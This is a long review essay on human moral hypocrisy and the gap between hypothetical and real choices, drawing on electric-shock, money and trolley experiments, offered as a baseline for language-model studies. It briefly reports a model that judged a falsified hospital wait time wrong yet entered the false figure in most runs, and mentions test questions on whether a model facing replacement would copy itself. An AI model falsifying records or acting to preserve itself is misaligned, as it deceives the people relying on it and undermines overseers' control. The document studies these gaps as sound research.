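# Human moral hypocrisy and the gap between hypothetical and real choices, as a baseline for language models

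## What is compared when people and models say one thing and do another

Moral hypocrisy ordinarily means condemning conduct that one engages in oneself. Psychologists study it as part of the wider question of how closely people's moral opinions, and their statements about what they would do, match their conduct when a choice is real and requires them to give something up. Researchers now run similar studies on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some models choose an action but label it wrong when answering as an observer. Deciding whether this differs from human behavior requires evidence about what people do, and the answer also depends on how researchers measure it.

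In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave volunteers in Cambridge £20 each, which they could spend to spare another person painful electric shocks. The volunteers kept £12.52 on average, whereas people who only imagined the situation said they would keep £1.53. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a scenario about Dana, a hospital clerk whose job depends on a bonus for short emergency-room waits. As an observer, the model said Dana should enter the true wait of 38 minutes, but in Dana's place it entered a false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

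The two studies make different comparisons, although their findings look like the same failing. FeldmanHall and colleagues compared one group's imagined choices with another group's real choices, without considering what either group thought was right. Reblitz-Richardson compared a model's verdict on what was right with the same model's choice, and the hospital and bonus involved were imaginary.

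Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory dominated the study of moral development, interviewed people about invented dilemmas (the best known asks whether a man named Heinz may steal a drug to save his wife's life) and assigned them to one of six stages by the reasons they gave. He also held that "he who knows the good chooses the good", as quoted in *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education* (Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues, 2019). Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed studies that related moral reasoning to delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. Overall, the studies seemed to support a link, though Blasi thought the support needed qualifying in each area. Darnell and colleagues summarise the result by saying that moral reasoning accounted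 for only 10% of the variance in moral behaviour, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

Kohlberg's stages grade how a person argues, and two people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal. A weak link between stage and honesty could therefore arise even if everybody did what they thought right, so that figure doesn't quite prove that people act against their own judgment. In the review, Blasi stressed the need to clarify what "consistency" between moral thought and moral action means.

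### Four kinds of response

Suppose Maria's office will hold a blood drive on Friday. If someone asks her whether healthy people ought to give blood, her answer is a third-person judgment, a view about what someone in a situation ought to do or whether what they did was wrong. If someone asks what she would do if an office like hers held a blood drive, her answer "I'd give" is a hypothetical choice, a statement of what one would do in a described situation with nothing at stake. If someone asks what she expects to do this Friday, she may think of her deadline and answer "probably not", which is a self-forecast, a prediction of her own future conduct. On Friday she gives blood or doesn't, and that is her real choice.

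Hypothetical choices and self-forecasts are easy to confuse because a question that begins "would you" can elicit either. They differ when people expect to fall short of what they think is right. Maria can think that she ought to give, predict that she won't, and be right about both. Notre Dame News quotes Ann Tenbrunsel, who studies business ethics, as saying that people expect to behave ethically, do not, and afterwards believe that they did. Interviewing people about their past conduct is therefore a poor substitute for observing it.

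Here, a choice counts as real if the chooser believes it will have its stated consequences. The Cambridge volunteers were watching recorded films of shocks, so their money spared no one that day, but they believed it would. The researchers left out four people who expressed serious doubts.

Comparing different pairs of responses measures different gaps. The hypothetical–real gap is the difference between hypothetical and real choices in the same dilemma. The judgment–action gap is the difference between what a person or model judges right and what that person or model does. When people or models predict their own behavior and then act differently, they make a prediction error, which need not involve a moral failing.

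We can learn little about one pair of measures from studying another, and even within one pair, the direction of the gap can change with the details of the dilemma. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students dilemmas in which sacrificing one or a few people would save more. After each dilemma, they asked "Is it acceptable to…?" and then "Would you…?". The students accepted the sacrifice 43% of the time and said they would carry it out 51% of the time. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, they accepted it more often (38%) than they said they would do it (30%). Anyone extrapolating from the results for strangers would have predicted the wrong direction for relatives. Both questions were hypothetical, so the results don't show what people do when a life is really at risk.

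Models also give different answers when asked what is right and what someone would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, released in 2024 and 2025, on scenarios in which the witness to a crime may have close ties to the culprit. Each model answered three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it? The median rate of "yes" to the question about rightness was above 0.9 for every model. Predictions about people were much lower and fell as the tie grew closer. The models' answers about themselves stayed nearer to their answers about what is right. This does not show that the models would act on their moral judgments, because "Do you report it?" elicits only a hypothetical choice.

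Third-person judgments also vary with the version of a dilemma. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, used a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway train from five people onto one. More people thought that a passenger on the train should divert it than thought a bystander should. This preference reversed when the researchers gave the same dilemma the form of an imagined game show with prize money to lose, and reversed back when they staged the game in the laboratory with real decisions. So if a study takes its judgments from one version of a dilemma and its actions from another, some of the gap between them may come from the change of version.

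### Three ways to measure a gap

Once the pair is settled, the gap can be measured in at least three ways. The level gap is the difference between two group averages, such as the share of people who say they would harm and the share who do. The contradiction rate is the share of individuals who act against their own earlier answer (for a model, usually the share of scenarios). The predictive correlation measures how well people's answers predict their own conduct, regardless of the group averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 the answer doesn't help predict the act.

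In an invented example, 60 of 100 people say they would refuse to harm someone for money, and 60 refuse when the offer is real. The totals match, but the 60 who refuse may not be the same people who said they would.

| | Refused | Harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would refuse | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Said they would harm | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The level gap is zero, yet half the group did the opposite of what they said, with 25 people switching in each direction. Of the 60 who said they would refuse, 25 (42%) did harm. The predictive correlation is slightly negative (−0.04) because people who said they would harm were slightly more likely to refuse (25 of 40) than people who said they would refuse (35 of 60).

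The contradiction rate of 50% should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If the two answers were unrelated and each was "refuse" 60% of the time, 48 people in 100 would give mismatched answers by chance. A rate near 50% may therefore reflect mostly random answers rather than hypocrisy.

The direction of the mismatch also matters. Health psychologists draw the same kind of table for people who do or don't intend to exercise. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* calls people who intended to be active but were not "inclined abstainers", and people who were active without intending to be "disinclined actors". The moral counterpart of the inclined abstainer is a person who promises to refuse to do harm and then does it. Reblitz-Richardson counts only this kind of contradiction. A scenario scores 1 if the model's stable judgment names an acceptable option but the model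 takes the violating option in most runs. A study that counted reversals in both directions would report a higher figure from the same data.

In another version of the example, 60 people again say they would refuse but only 30 do, all of them from among the 60. The level gap is 30 percentage points and the contradiction rate is 30%, but the predictive correlation rises to 0.53. With sums of money, the correlation can be 1 even when everyone breaks their word, as would happen if everyone kept exactly £5 more than they had said they would.

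### Designs, effect sizes and uncertainty

Whether the same people give both kinds of response determines which of these measures a study can produce. In a between-subjects design, different people give each kind, as in Cambridge. Only a within-subjects design, in which the same people give both, as the French students did, can show that a particular person contradicted themselves.

A between-subjects study still gives a minimum contradiction rate if the groups are alike, but no useful maximum. If 60 in 100 of one group say they would refuse and only 30 in 100 of the other do refuse, at least 30 in 100 would have had to switch had the same people done both. Averages from a within-subjects study have the same weakness when the individual pairings are missing. The 43% and 51% that Tassy and colleagues found are consistent with anywhere from 8 to 94 mismatches in every 100 pairs of answers.

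When the same people are asked twice, they remember their first answer and may want to look consistent, which would shrink the gap. Reblitz-Richardson avoided this with a language model by putting the judgment question and the action question in separate calls, so the model had no earlier answer to be consistent with. People can rarely be made to forget their first answer, and this difference alone could make a model look less consistent than a person.

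To compare level gaps across studies that use different units, psychologists often use the effect size Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The Cambridge gap has a *d* of 2.05, while the students' gap of 8 points, with a spread of about 18, has a *d* a little under 0.5. Because *d* measures only the difference between averages, it is zero in the 100-person example. Dividing by the spread also means that a modest difference can produce an enormous *d* when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a model's *d* and a human one are not directly comparable.

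Any such figure is also uncertain, and researchers usually express this with a 95% confidence interval. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the 25 people out of 60 who broke their word, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 30% to 54%. For Dana's 20 false entries in 32 runs, it gives 45% to 77%, so it is still unclear whether the model falsifies the figure more than half the time. When the interval around a gap includes zero, the data are compatible with no gap.

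### What it means for a language model to act

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests. It usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and researchers ask it many times for that reason.

In many studies the model "acts" by picking an option; in the Dana scenario, it was told to reply with only a letter. In other studies the model calls a tool by writing a command, and the software around it sends the email or edits the file. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call that software a scaffold and a model inside one an agent. They argue that answers to a questionnaire are unlikely to represent what an agent based on the same model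 will do. A questionnaire might state in a few lines that the model faces replacement tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. An agent at work would have to work out the same fact from emails, chat messages and files, and would have far more than two options. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

There is some evidence that models choose differently when a dilemma is presented in more detail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, cast 12 models as androids in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, with the game's images and dialogue and a running memory. Nine of the 12 chose significantly differently in these scenes than in a bare text version of the dilemma. Both versions put the model in a role that calls for a choice, so the comparison shows the effect of a richer description and does not measure the gap between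 judgment and action.

When a model outputs a letter or a move in a recorded game, it may not be making a real choice in the sense used for people. A real choice would require the model to believe that the consequences are real, and it is unclear what would count as belief in a model, or whether the model treats a given scenario as a test. A tool call that actually deletes a file is closer to a real choice, at least in its effects.

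This is also why a human comparison is needed, and why it is hard to make. We can't judge whether 20 false entries in 32 runs is a lot without knowing how many clerks would do the same with their jobs at risk. Models learn from text that people wrote, so some of their inconsistency might be copied from ours. The baseline needed is the gap between what people say and do in the same task under the same conditions. Comparing Dana's false entries with the money the Cambridge volunteers kept would not provide it, because the two studies differ in the pair of responses compared, the design and the stakes.

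## Experiments that set real money against another person's pain

A human baseline for paid harm requires participants who believe they are hurting someone for their own profit. FeldmanHall and colleagues went to great lengths to create that belief in their Cambridge experiment, and several objections to their result concern how they did it.

Each volunteer was the Decider and met the Receiver, who posed as a second volunteer but worked for the researchers. Both signed forms consenting to electric shocks. The Decider sat in the Receiver's chair, took a mild sample shock on the wrist and rated the pain on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 3.25. The Decider then moved to another room and received a £20 note.

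In each of the twenty rounds that followed, the Decider could spend up to £1 to weaken the next shock. Spending the full £1 cancelled the shock, and spending nothing sent the strongest one. The Decider then watched one of the recorded four-second films of the Receiver's hand reacting to a real shock, believing it was live. After the last round, a button multiplied the remaining money by a random number from 1 to 10, so a Decider who spent nothing could hope for up to £200. If all ten numbers were equally likely, each pound spent on the Receiver reduced the Decider's expected winnings by £5.50.

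In Study 1a, 88 people read an outline of this task and predicted whether future participants would do more or less harm when the shocks were real than when they were hypothetical. Most (74%) expected less harm when the shocks were real. They were predicting other people's behavior, and they gave only the direction of the difference, not its size.

Study 1b, the source of the £12.52 and £1.53 averages, had the opposite result. It compared 20 real Deciders with 26 readers of a short written scenario. All the Deciders kept some money, but only 7% of the readers said they would. If the two groups were alike, more than nine in ten people would say they'd give up all the money and then keep some.

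That is a strict standard, because a Decider who spent £19.90 on the Receiver would still count as having kept something. The average Decider spent £7.48, or 37p a round. Deciders plainly cared about the Receiver somewhat, but much less than the readers imagined they would.

### Adding detail to the imagined version

Study 2 is less well known than the main finding, but it changes how to interpret the gap between hypothetical and real choices. FeldmanHall and colleagues gave new participants three more hypothetical versions of the task, each closer to the real one.

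| Version | People | Format | Met the Receiver and felt a sample shock | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scenario | 26 | Short text | No | Imaginary |
| Enriched scenario | 63 | Longer text | No | Imaginary |
| Trial by trial | 18 | 20 rounds on a computer | No | Imaginary |
| Near-real | 15 | 20 rounds on a computer | Yes | Imaginary |
| Real | 20 | 20 rounds on a computer | Yes | £20, and shocks the Deciders believed in |

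(The article gives the number of new participants as 93, but the three new groups add up to 96, and the published test statistics fit 96.)

The more detail people had, the more imaginary money they kept, and each hypothetical version differed significantly from the next. In the near-real version, people had no money at stake and knew that nobody would get a shock, but they kept about as much as the Deciders with a £20 note. The published comparison is t(33) = −0.11, where *t* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. With a spread of about £5 in each group, the averages differed by roughly 20p.

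The near-real version was just as hypothetical as the short text, so the readers' generosity in Study 1b may have come partly from how little detail the description gave, and not only from having nothing at stake. A gap between a language model's questionnaire answers and its conduct as an agent is ambiguous in the same way, because it combines the effect of acting with the effect of knowing more about the situation.

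The groups were small, however, at 15 and 20 people. With a standard deviation near £5, the 95% confidence interval extends about £3.50 on either side of the observed difference. The data rule out only differences larger than roughly £3.50 to £4, so real stakes could still have added a few pounds. That would be about a third of the original £11 gap, and the change of description and format would account for the rest.

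People kept more money in the near-real version than in the trial-by-trial version, although the format was the same and they had also met the Receiver and felt a sample shock. This is surprising, because meeting the victim might be expected to make people kinder. FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute the result to the richer context. Another possibility is that the sample shock reassured people. Those who read the short text were told that the shocks were painful and had to imagine how painful, whereas those in the near-real version had felt a low-level shock of the kind that Deciders rated at about 3 out of 10.

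### Weaknesses of the design

The written question is probably the weakest part of Study 1b. Readers could either spend their £20 to stop every shock or keep the money and let the other volunteer be shocked. If two of the 26 readers kept all £20 and the rest kept nothing, the average kept would be £1.54 and the standard deviation £5.43, almost exactly the published figures. The readers' answers were therefore all-or-nothing, while the Deciders made 20 graded choices.

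Rounding can't explain the whole gap, since a reader who would really keep £12.52 is closer to £20 than to nothing. But the two formats pose different moral problems. A reader has to choose outright between the money and the Receiver, whereas a Decider can give the Receiver some protection in every round and still keep most of the money. Study 2 doesn't separate this difference from the effect of detail, because the switch from text to computer introduced both the 20 rounds and a more vivid task. The comparison between the short and long texts is better evidence for an effect of detail, because both were written scenarios.

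The groups also differed in gender balance and in how the study was described to them. Women made up 9 of the 20 Deciders and 18 of the 26 readers, although the gap remained significant after adjusting for gender. The researchers recruited the Deciders for a study of economic decisions, to avoid priming moral attitudes, but told the readers to imagine a psychology experiment. An economic label might well encourage people to think about profit. FeldmanHall and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that the difference was too large for recruitment to explain all of it. That seems right for a gap of £11, but their argument doesn't establish how much of the gap came from recruitment.

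The experiment relied on deception, and a Decider who suspected that the shocks were fake would have had no reason to pay to prevent them. The researchers had several answers to this. The 20 people left after the exclusions rated their belief at 1.85 on average, where 1 meant complete belief and 8 meant none. The 15 firmest believers kept £11.75 on average, nearly as much as the full group. Six Deciders knew of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks were bogus, and one of them said they had assumed "you couldn't do that anymore" and so took these shocks to be real. The researchers also argued that anyone who kept the money because they thought the shocks were fake would want to say so, to avoid looking immoral.

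Most of this is persuasive, though a Decider might equally stay quiet for fear of spoiling the study. The correlation between doubt and money kept was 0.28, which was not significant, but in a group of 20 it would have had to exceed about 0.44 to be significant. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, a commentary on a later experiment with mice, Colman, Gold and Pulford ask whether "the participants or the experimenters" are the ones deceived. They cite evidence that people who have been through one deceptive experiment stay suspicious for months. The Cambridge volunteers came from a standing panel and the local postgraduate community, where word of the deception could have spread.

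Undeclared doubt could also explain why the near-real and real groups behaved alike, since both may have thought that nobody was getting hurt. The £11.75 that the firm believers kept counts against this, but that figure rests on 15 people's ratings of their own belief.

### The same people in both versions

The brain-imaging follow-up addresses two of these weaknesses, because the same people made both real and hypothetical choices in the same format. In *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues scanned 14 people while they did a real version, an imagined version and a control task with no moral content. In the imagined version, people saw a blue screen instead of the video.

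Participants kept £15.77 when the choice was real and £14.45 when they imagined it. The difference of £1.32 was statistically significant (p = 0.025, meaning that a gap this large would turn up by chance in about one in 40 studies if there were no real difference). It is about an eighth of the gap in Study 1b and well below what Study 2 could have detected. Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap relative to the spread between individuals, falls from 2.05 to about 0.4.

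The two findings are compatible. Most of the gap disappears once people imagine the whole task round by round, but real stakes still seem to make them a little more selfish. The size of that remaining effect is uncertain because, with only 14 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20p to £2.45.

The published figures also allow an estimate of the predictive correlation, which Study 1b couldn't provide. The two spreads and the test statistic imply a correlation of about 0.83 between what a person kept hypothetically and what the same person kept for real. In this task, hypothetical choices were a good guide to who would be more selfish than whom. The estimate is uncertain (the interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.95) and may be too high, since anyone who does both versions can remember the earlier choices and try to match them.

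In the scanner, real and imagined decisions both activated several regions that researchers associate with empathy, including the insula. Imagined decisions more strongly involved the hippocampus and posterior cingulate cortex, which are also active when people picture future events. Real decisions activated the amygdala more, a region that responds to emotionally important things. People reported no more distress in the real version than in the imagined one, and FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that the amygdala activity may have reflected how much the decision mattered rather than how upsetting it was. A region's activity is only indirect evidence of what a person was feeling.

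Doubt was at least as common here as before. The researchers excluded four of the 20 people they scanned for questioning whether the shocks were real, and two more because of scanning errors. *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (2015) reports another experiment using the task, in which two of 19 people were excluded for the same doubt. Across the three experiments, ten of 63 people doubted the set-up openly enough to be excluded.

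### The hot–cold empathy gap

FeldmanHall and colleagues explain their results partly through the hot–cold empathy gap, an idea from the economist George Loewenstein. People in a "cold" state, who aren't hungry, frightened or in pain at that moment, underestimate how much a "hot" state would change what they want. For example, smokers with no craving underestimate how much they will value a cigarette once a craving comes.

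Applied to the shocks, the argument is that people who only read about the choice have a firm rule against hurting others for money but only a faint sense of what the money would be worth, so they easily follow the rule. A Decider has the actual cash and no longer has to imagine its appeal. The more detail the hypothetical version gives, the less people have to imagine, and the closer their answers come to the real choice.

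There is a difficulty with this. Another person's pain is also something that a cold reader might underestimate, and that error would push the other way, making people kinder in reality than they had imagined. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, set the problem out in a small model. A person's willingness to pay to avoid something unpleasant, *w*, depends on the pain of paying, *x*, and on how bad the unpleasant thing is, *y*. It falls as *x* rises and rises with *y*. If people underestimate both when nothing is at stake, the hypothetical–real gap in *w* has two parts that work against each other:

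*w*(hypothetical) − *w*(real) ≈ (too little pain of paying, which raises the hypothetical figure) − (too little dread of the unpleasant thing, which lowers it)

The sign depends on which error is larger. Kang and Camerer tested this with unappealing food such as pigs' feet and canned oysters. Twenty-seven people bid up to $4 for the right not to eat each item, at first in imagination and then for real, with one item that they would actually have to eat if they bid too little. They bid more when the choice was real. Disgust, it seems, was harder to imagine than the loss of a few dollars. (The imagined round always came first, so the order of the rounds may have contributed.)

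In Cambridge the hypothetical figure was higher, so on this model people underestimated the pull of the money by more than they underestimated their concern for the Receiver. That describes the result reasonably well, but no one could have predicted it from the hot–cold gap. The near-real version also fits the theory poorly, because participants with no banknote in front of them kept as much as those who had one. A vivid description may be enough to create a hot state, or the readers may have been generous more because the question was blunt than because of any failure of empathy.

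### How people price a stranger's pain

Two years later, in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) reported experiments in which most people would give up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare themselves, which sounds like the opposite of the earlier result.

The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly divided 160 people, none of them actors, into 80 deciders and 80 receivers, who never learned whom they were paired with. Everyone received shocks adjusted to their own pain threshold. Each decider then made 150 to 160 choices, alone and in secret, between a smaller sum with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more, for example 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. Half of the choices involved shocks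 to the decider and half involved shocks to the receiver, but the decider always got the money. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

On average, people paid 20p per shock to reduce their own pain and 40p per shock to reduce the receiver's. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the receiver. They also took longer over decisions about the receiver, and the most altruistic people took the longest.

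Crockett and colleagues call this valuation "hyperaltruistic", but it is consistent with the Cambridge result. The deciders cared more about the stranger's pain than about their own, yet they still accepted about 50p for each shock to the stranger. Someone who values a stranger's shock at 40p won't pay £1 to prevent it, and the Cambridge Deciders were spending 37p a round. The two experiments' figures are similar partly by luck, since the money in Cambridge bought a weaker shock instead of fewer shocks, and the multiplier made that money worth more. But both experiments found people who would pay something to protect a stranger and would also hurt that stranger for a modest sum.

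Crockett and colleagues found that people would harm others for money in a study with real receivers and no confederate, so the Cambridge volunteers' willingness to profit from shocks was probably not just a product of disbelief. This supports the real-choice half of the hypothetical–real gap used as a baseline. The other half, the near-perfect generosity of people answering a short written question, has no similar support.

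*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues, 2020) reports imagined choices in Crockett's format. In two online studies, 325 people made 70 graded choices, knowing that nobody would get a shock and that their pay wouldn't change. They picked the option with fewer shocks 46% of the time when the imagined victim was a stranger and 37% when it was themselves, so the preference for sparing others appeared in hypothetical choices as well. Yet they still chose the more harmful option for a stranger in 54% of decisions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 7% in Cambridge, because the researchers had selected the offers to be informative about each person's preferences, which makes close calls likely. It does suggest that people readily admit they would harm a stranger for a price when the question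 lets them name one.

The analysis that these studies share treats the price as a single number for each person, κ (kappa), which measures aversion to harm. If the more harmful option brings Δ*m* more money and Δ*s* more shocks, its extra value is

Δ*V* = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*.

At κ = 0 the person takes any profit whatever the harm, and the profit they require grows without limit as κ approaches 1. With money counted in pounds, a κ of one third means that the person is indifferent between accepting and refusing 50p for each extra shock. A separate parameter measures how consistently the person chooses. Measuring the two separately would also be useful with language models, because it distinguishes a model that is willing to harm from one whose choices are erratic.

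### Replications and limits

Other laboratories have repeated Crockett's finding several times. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, offered 63 people combinations of money and shocks and carried out a random selection of the deals they accepted, with the next participant as the other person. Participants accepted fewer offers when the other person would take the shocks than when they would get both the money and the shocks themselves, which matches Crockett's finding. But they were least willing to take shocks so that the other person could have the money. How generous people were in sparing the other person shocks did not predict how generous they were in taking shocks for that person's benefit. *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others* (2022) used bids instead of choices, with 63 pairs of people.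 On average they bid 8.06 units to reduce their own pain, 9.30 to reduce a romantic partner's and 9.53 to reduce a stranger's.

It isn't settled why people give up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare themselves. They don't seem to think the stranger's pain is worse. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (2025), participants worked to spare another person shocks, but rated a single shock as slightly less painful for that person (3.60) than for themselves (4.00). A dislike of profiting from harm may partly explain the difference. *Social redistribution of pain and money* (2015) reports that when people divided shocks between themselves and someone else, without money involved, 15 of 47 took more than half. In Crockett's experiments, which did involve money, over half of the participants put the other person first.

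The preference also depends on how researchers describe the money. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found it again in 80 people who could gain money from shocks, but it disappeared when the same people could use the shocks to avoid losing money. The preference may not extend to other kinds of harm. Crockett's volunteers gave only 20% of their winnings to charity, and in *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* (2026), people were readier to risk another person's money than their own. A baseline taken from electric shocks may therefore be a poor guide to a falsified hospital record, where nobody's pain is visible.

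The Cambridge comparison between real and imagined harm has been checked much less. Bostyn (2018) knew of only one earlier study that had directly compared hypothetical moral judgment with real behaviour, which was FeldmanHall's. Trolley-style experiments with shocks have since made a similar comparison, but no one appears to have independently replicated the result of £12.52 against £1.53. Later paid-harm studies have mostly varied who gets the shock or what kind of person is deciding, and some still rely on a confederate. *Brain Activation Features in Response to the Expectation of Receiving Rewards* (2025) describes a task in which participants drew lots for their roles, but all of them were assigned to be the person who could shock an assistant for money, and the assistant never got a shock.

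One later experiment is closer to the comparison researchers make with language models, because it compares people's choices with their own moral judgments. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed 61 people who had made choices that traded off money against shocks to a stranger. At least a week later, the same people rated how blameworthy it was to choose the harmful option, without knowing that they were judging the trials they had faced themselves. The delay and their not knowing this reduce the pressure to be consistent, much as asking for choices and judgments in separate calls does for a model.

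For each trial, the researchers multiplied the blame a person assigned by that person's estimated probability of choosing harm, then added up the results. By this measure, 97% of participants showed at least some hypocrisy. People with higher scores were less willing to make a physical effort to earn money for somebody else, but just as willing to do it for themselves. An earlier analysis of the same data had linked higher scores to more guilt and conflict during the choices, which looks more like weakness of will than a cynical double standard.

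The 97% figure is less damning than it sounds. The statistical model assigns every choice some probability, however small, so almost anyone who assigns any blame scores above zero. Someone who rarely chose the harmful options and thought them only slightly blameworthy would still be among the 97%.

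## Sacrificial dilemmas with real shocks and real payments

People deciding in a sacrificial dilemma don't profit from the harm, whereas those who chose the shocks in the paid-harm experiments also kept the money. In the best-known sacrificial dilemma, the trolley dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one person on a side track. Participants say whether they would pull the lever, or whether pulling it would be right.

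Psychologists usually call pulling the lever utilitarian or consequentialist, because it leads to the fewest deaths. They call refusing deontological, because it respects a rule against harming an innocent person. The chooser gains nothing either way, so if people answer differently on paper and in the laboratory, greed can't be the reason. These experiments therefore give some idea of how large the gap between hypothetical and real choices can be without any temptation.

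### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version of the trolley problem with live mice. They ruled out human victims because people would have to consent to the shocks, whereas the person on the side track never consented.

Each of 192 students came to the laboratory alone and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but nonlethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out. The student could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. Many students would have heard of Milgram's obedience experiments, so the experimenter had told them beforehand that this one wasn't about obedience. No mouse got a shock. Another 83 students read a paragraph describing the same scene and answered "Would you press the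 button?"

In the laboratory, 84% pressed it, while only 66% of the readers said they would. The difference was 18 percentage points (rough 95% confidence interval 7 to 29) and remained significant after the researchers controlled for age and gender (p = 0.017). This is a Cohen's *d* of about 0.5, a quarter of the gap in Cambridge.

The two gaps also reflect differently on people. The Cambridge volunteers kept money that others said they would give up, which looks bad on almost any moral view. The Ghent students were more willing than the readers to hurt one innocent animal to spare five others, which a utilitarian would consider the better choice.

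Bostyn and colleagues found fewer refusals with real mice than with a written dilemma. Several earlier experiments that staged the dilemma in virtual reality had also found fewer refusals. These results were unexpected under dual-process theory, the leading theory in the field, which holds that an emotional reaction against doing harm competes with a calculation of costs and benefits. If so, real mice should provoke more emotion than a paragraph about mice, and so more refusals.

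The 18-point gap should be read with caution, partly because, as in the Cambridge study, it combines the effect of real stakes with that of a much richer situation. Many students also doubted that any shocks would follow. When researchers asked during the debriefing how sure students had been that there would be none, the average answer was 55%, and only 12 had been certain. Hindsight may have raised the average, since the debriefing itself revealed the deception. Students also rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7, which Bostyn and colleagues take as a sign that the set-up convinced most of them, and leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results. Even so, a student who thinks that probably nothing will happen is making a choice somewhere between a real and a hypothetical one.

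### Whether hypothetical answers predicted the real choice

A week or two before the laboratory session, the students rated how appropriate the sacrifice would be in each of ten trolley-style dilemmas about people, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 83 readers rated the same dilemmas before answering the question about the mice. The researchers could then test whether people who approved of sacrifice in these dilemmas were more likely to press the button.

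Bostyn and colleagues reported the result as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 means that each extra point on the scale doubles the odds of pressing, and 1 means that the scale makes no difference. The odds ratio was 2.14 for the readers, which was statistically significant, and 1.35 for the students with real mice, which was not (p = 0.41). Measures of empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking didn't predict the real choice either, although psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking were associated with approval of sacrifice in hypothetical dilemmas. The researchers concluded that such dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

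The ratings did predict how students felt about the decision. Those who approved more of sacrifice reported less doubt and discomfort. Among students who pressed the button, those with higher approval ratings pressed it sooner, by about 1.4 seconds for each point on the scale.

Four commentaries followed in 2019. In the most damaging one, *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that one significant result and one non-significant result don't amount to a significant difference between the two. They tested the difference directly and found it wasn't significant (p = 0.32). They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data, and it favoured "no difference" by about 3.5 to 1. They acknowledged that the study may have been too small to tell, since it had only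 a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the comparison between the two groups is unresolved, which they attribute to low power, but they defend the result for real mice alone. They calculate that 192 students gave them an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74 (a correlation of roughly 0.15) and a 97% chance of detecting one of 2.14. They argue that if the questionnaire had predicted real choices as well as it predicted imagined ones, they would almost certainly have detected the effect.

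The published figures don't support that much confidence. An odds ratio of 1.35 with the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.66 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. The estimate is imprecise partly because only about 31 of the 192 students refrained. The original article also reported a Bayes factor of 5.6 in favour of no link with the real choice. But the alternative hypothesis in that calculation put half its weight on odds ratios above about 7 or below one-seventh, so the Bayes factor does little to distinguish a modest link from none.

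Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, reanalysed the same data. The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal in each dilemma, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to get a relative preference. This preference predicted the real choice with an odds ratio of 1.56, just short of significance (p = 0.077), and a Bayes factor of 0.95, which is almost no evidence either way. Bostyn and Roets object that subtraction loses information, since a student who likes both options gets the same score as one who dislikes both. That is true, but the students had to choose between two options, so a relative preference seems the natural measure to compare with their choice. Neither analysis settles whether the ratings are linked to the real choice.

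The design makes the contrast between 2.14 and 1.35 even harder to interpret. The readers apparently answered the mouse question right after the ten dilemmas, in the same written format, while the other students came to a laboratory at least a week later. Answers given minutes apart would probably agree better than answers given a week apart, whether or not the choice was real.

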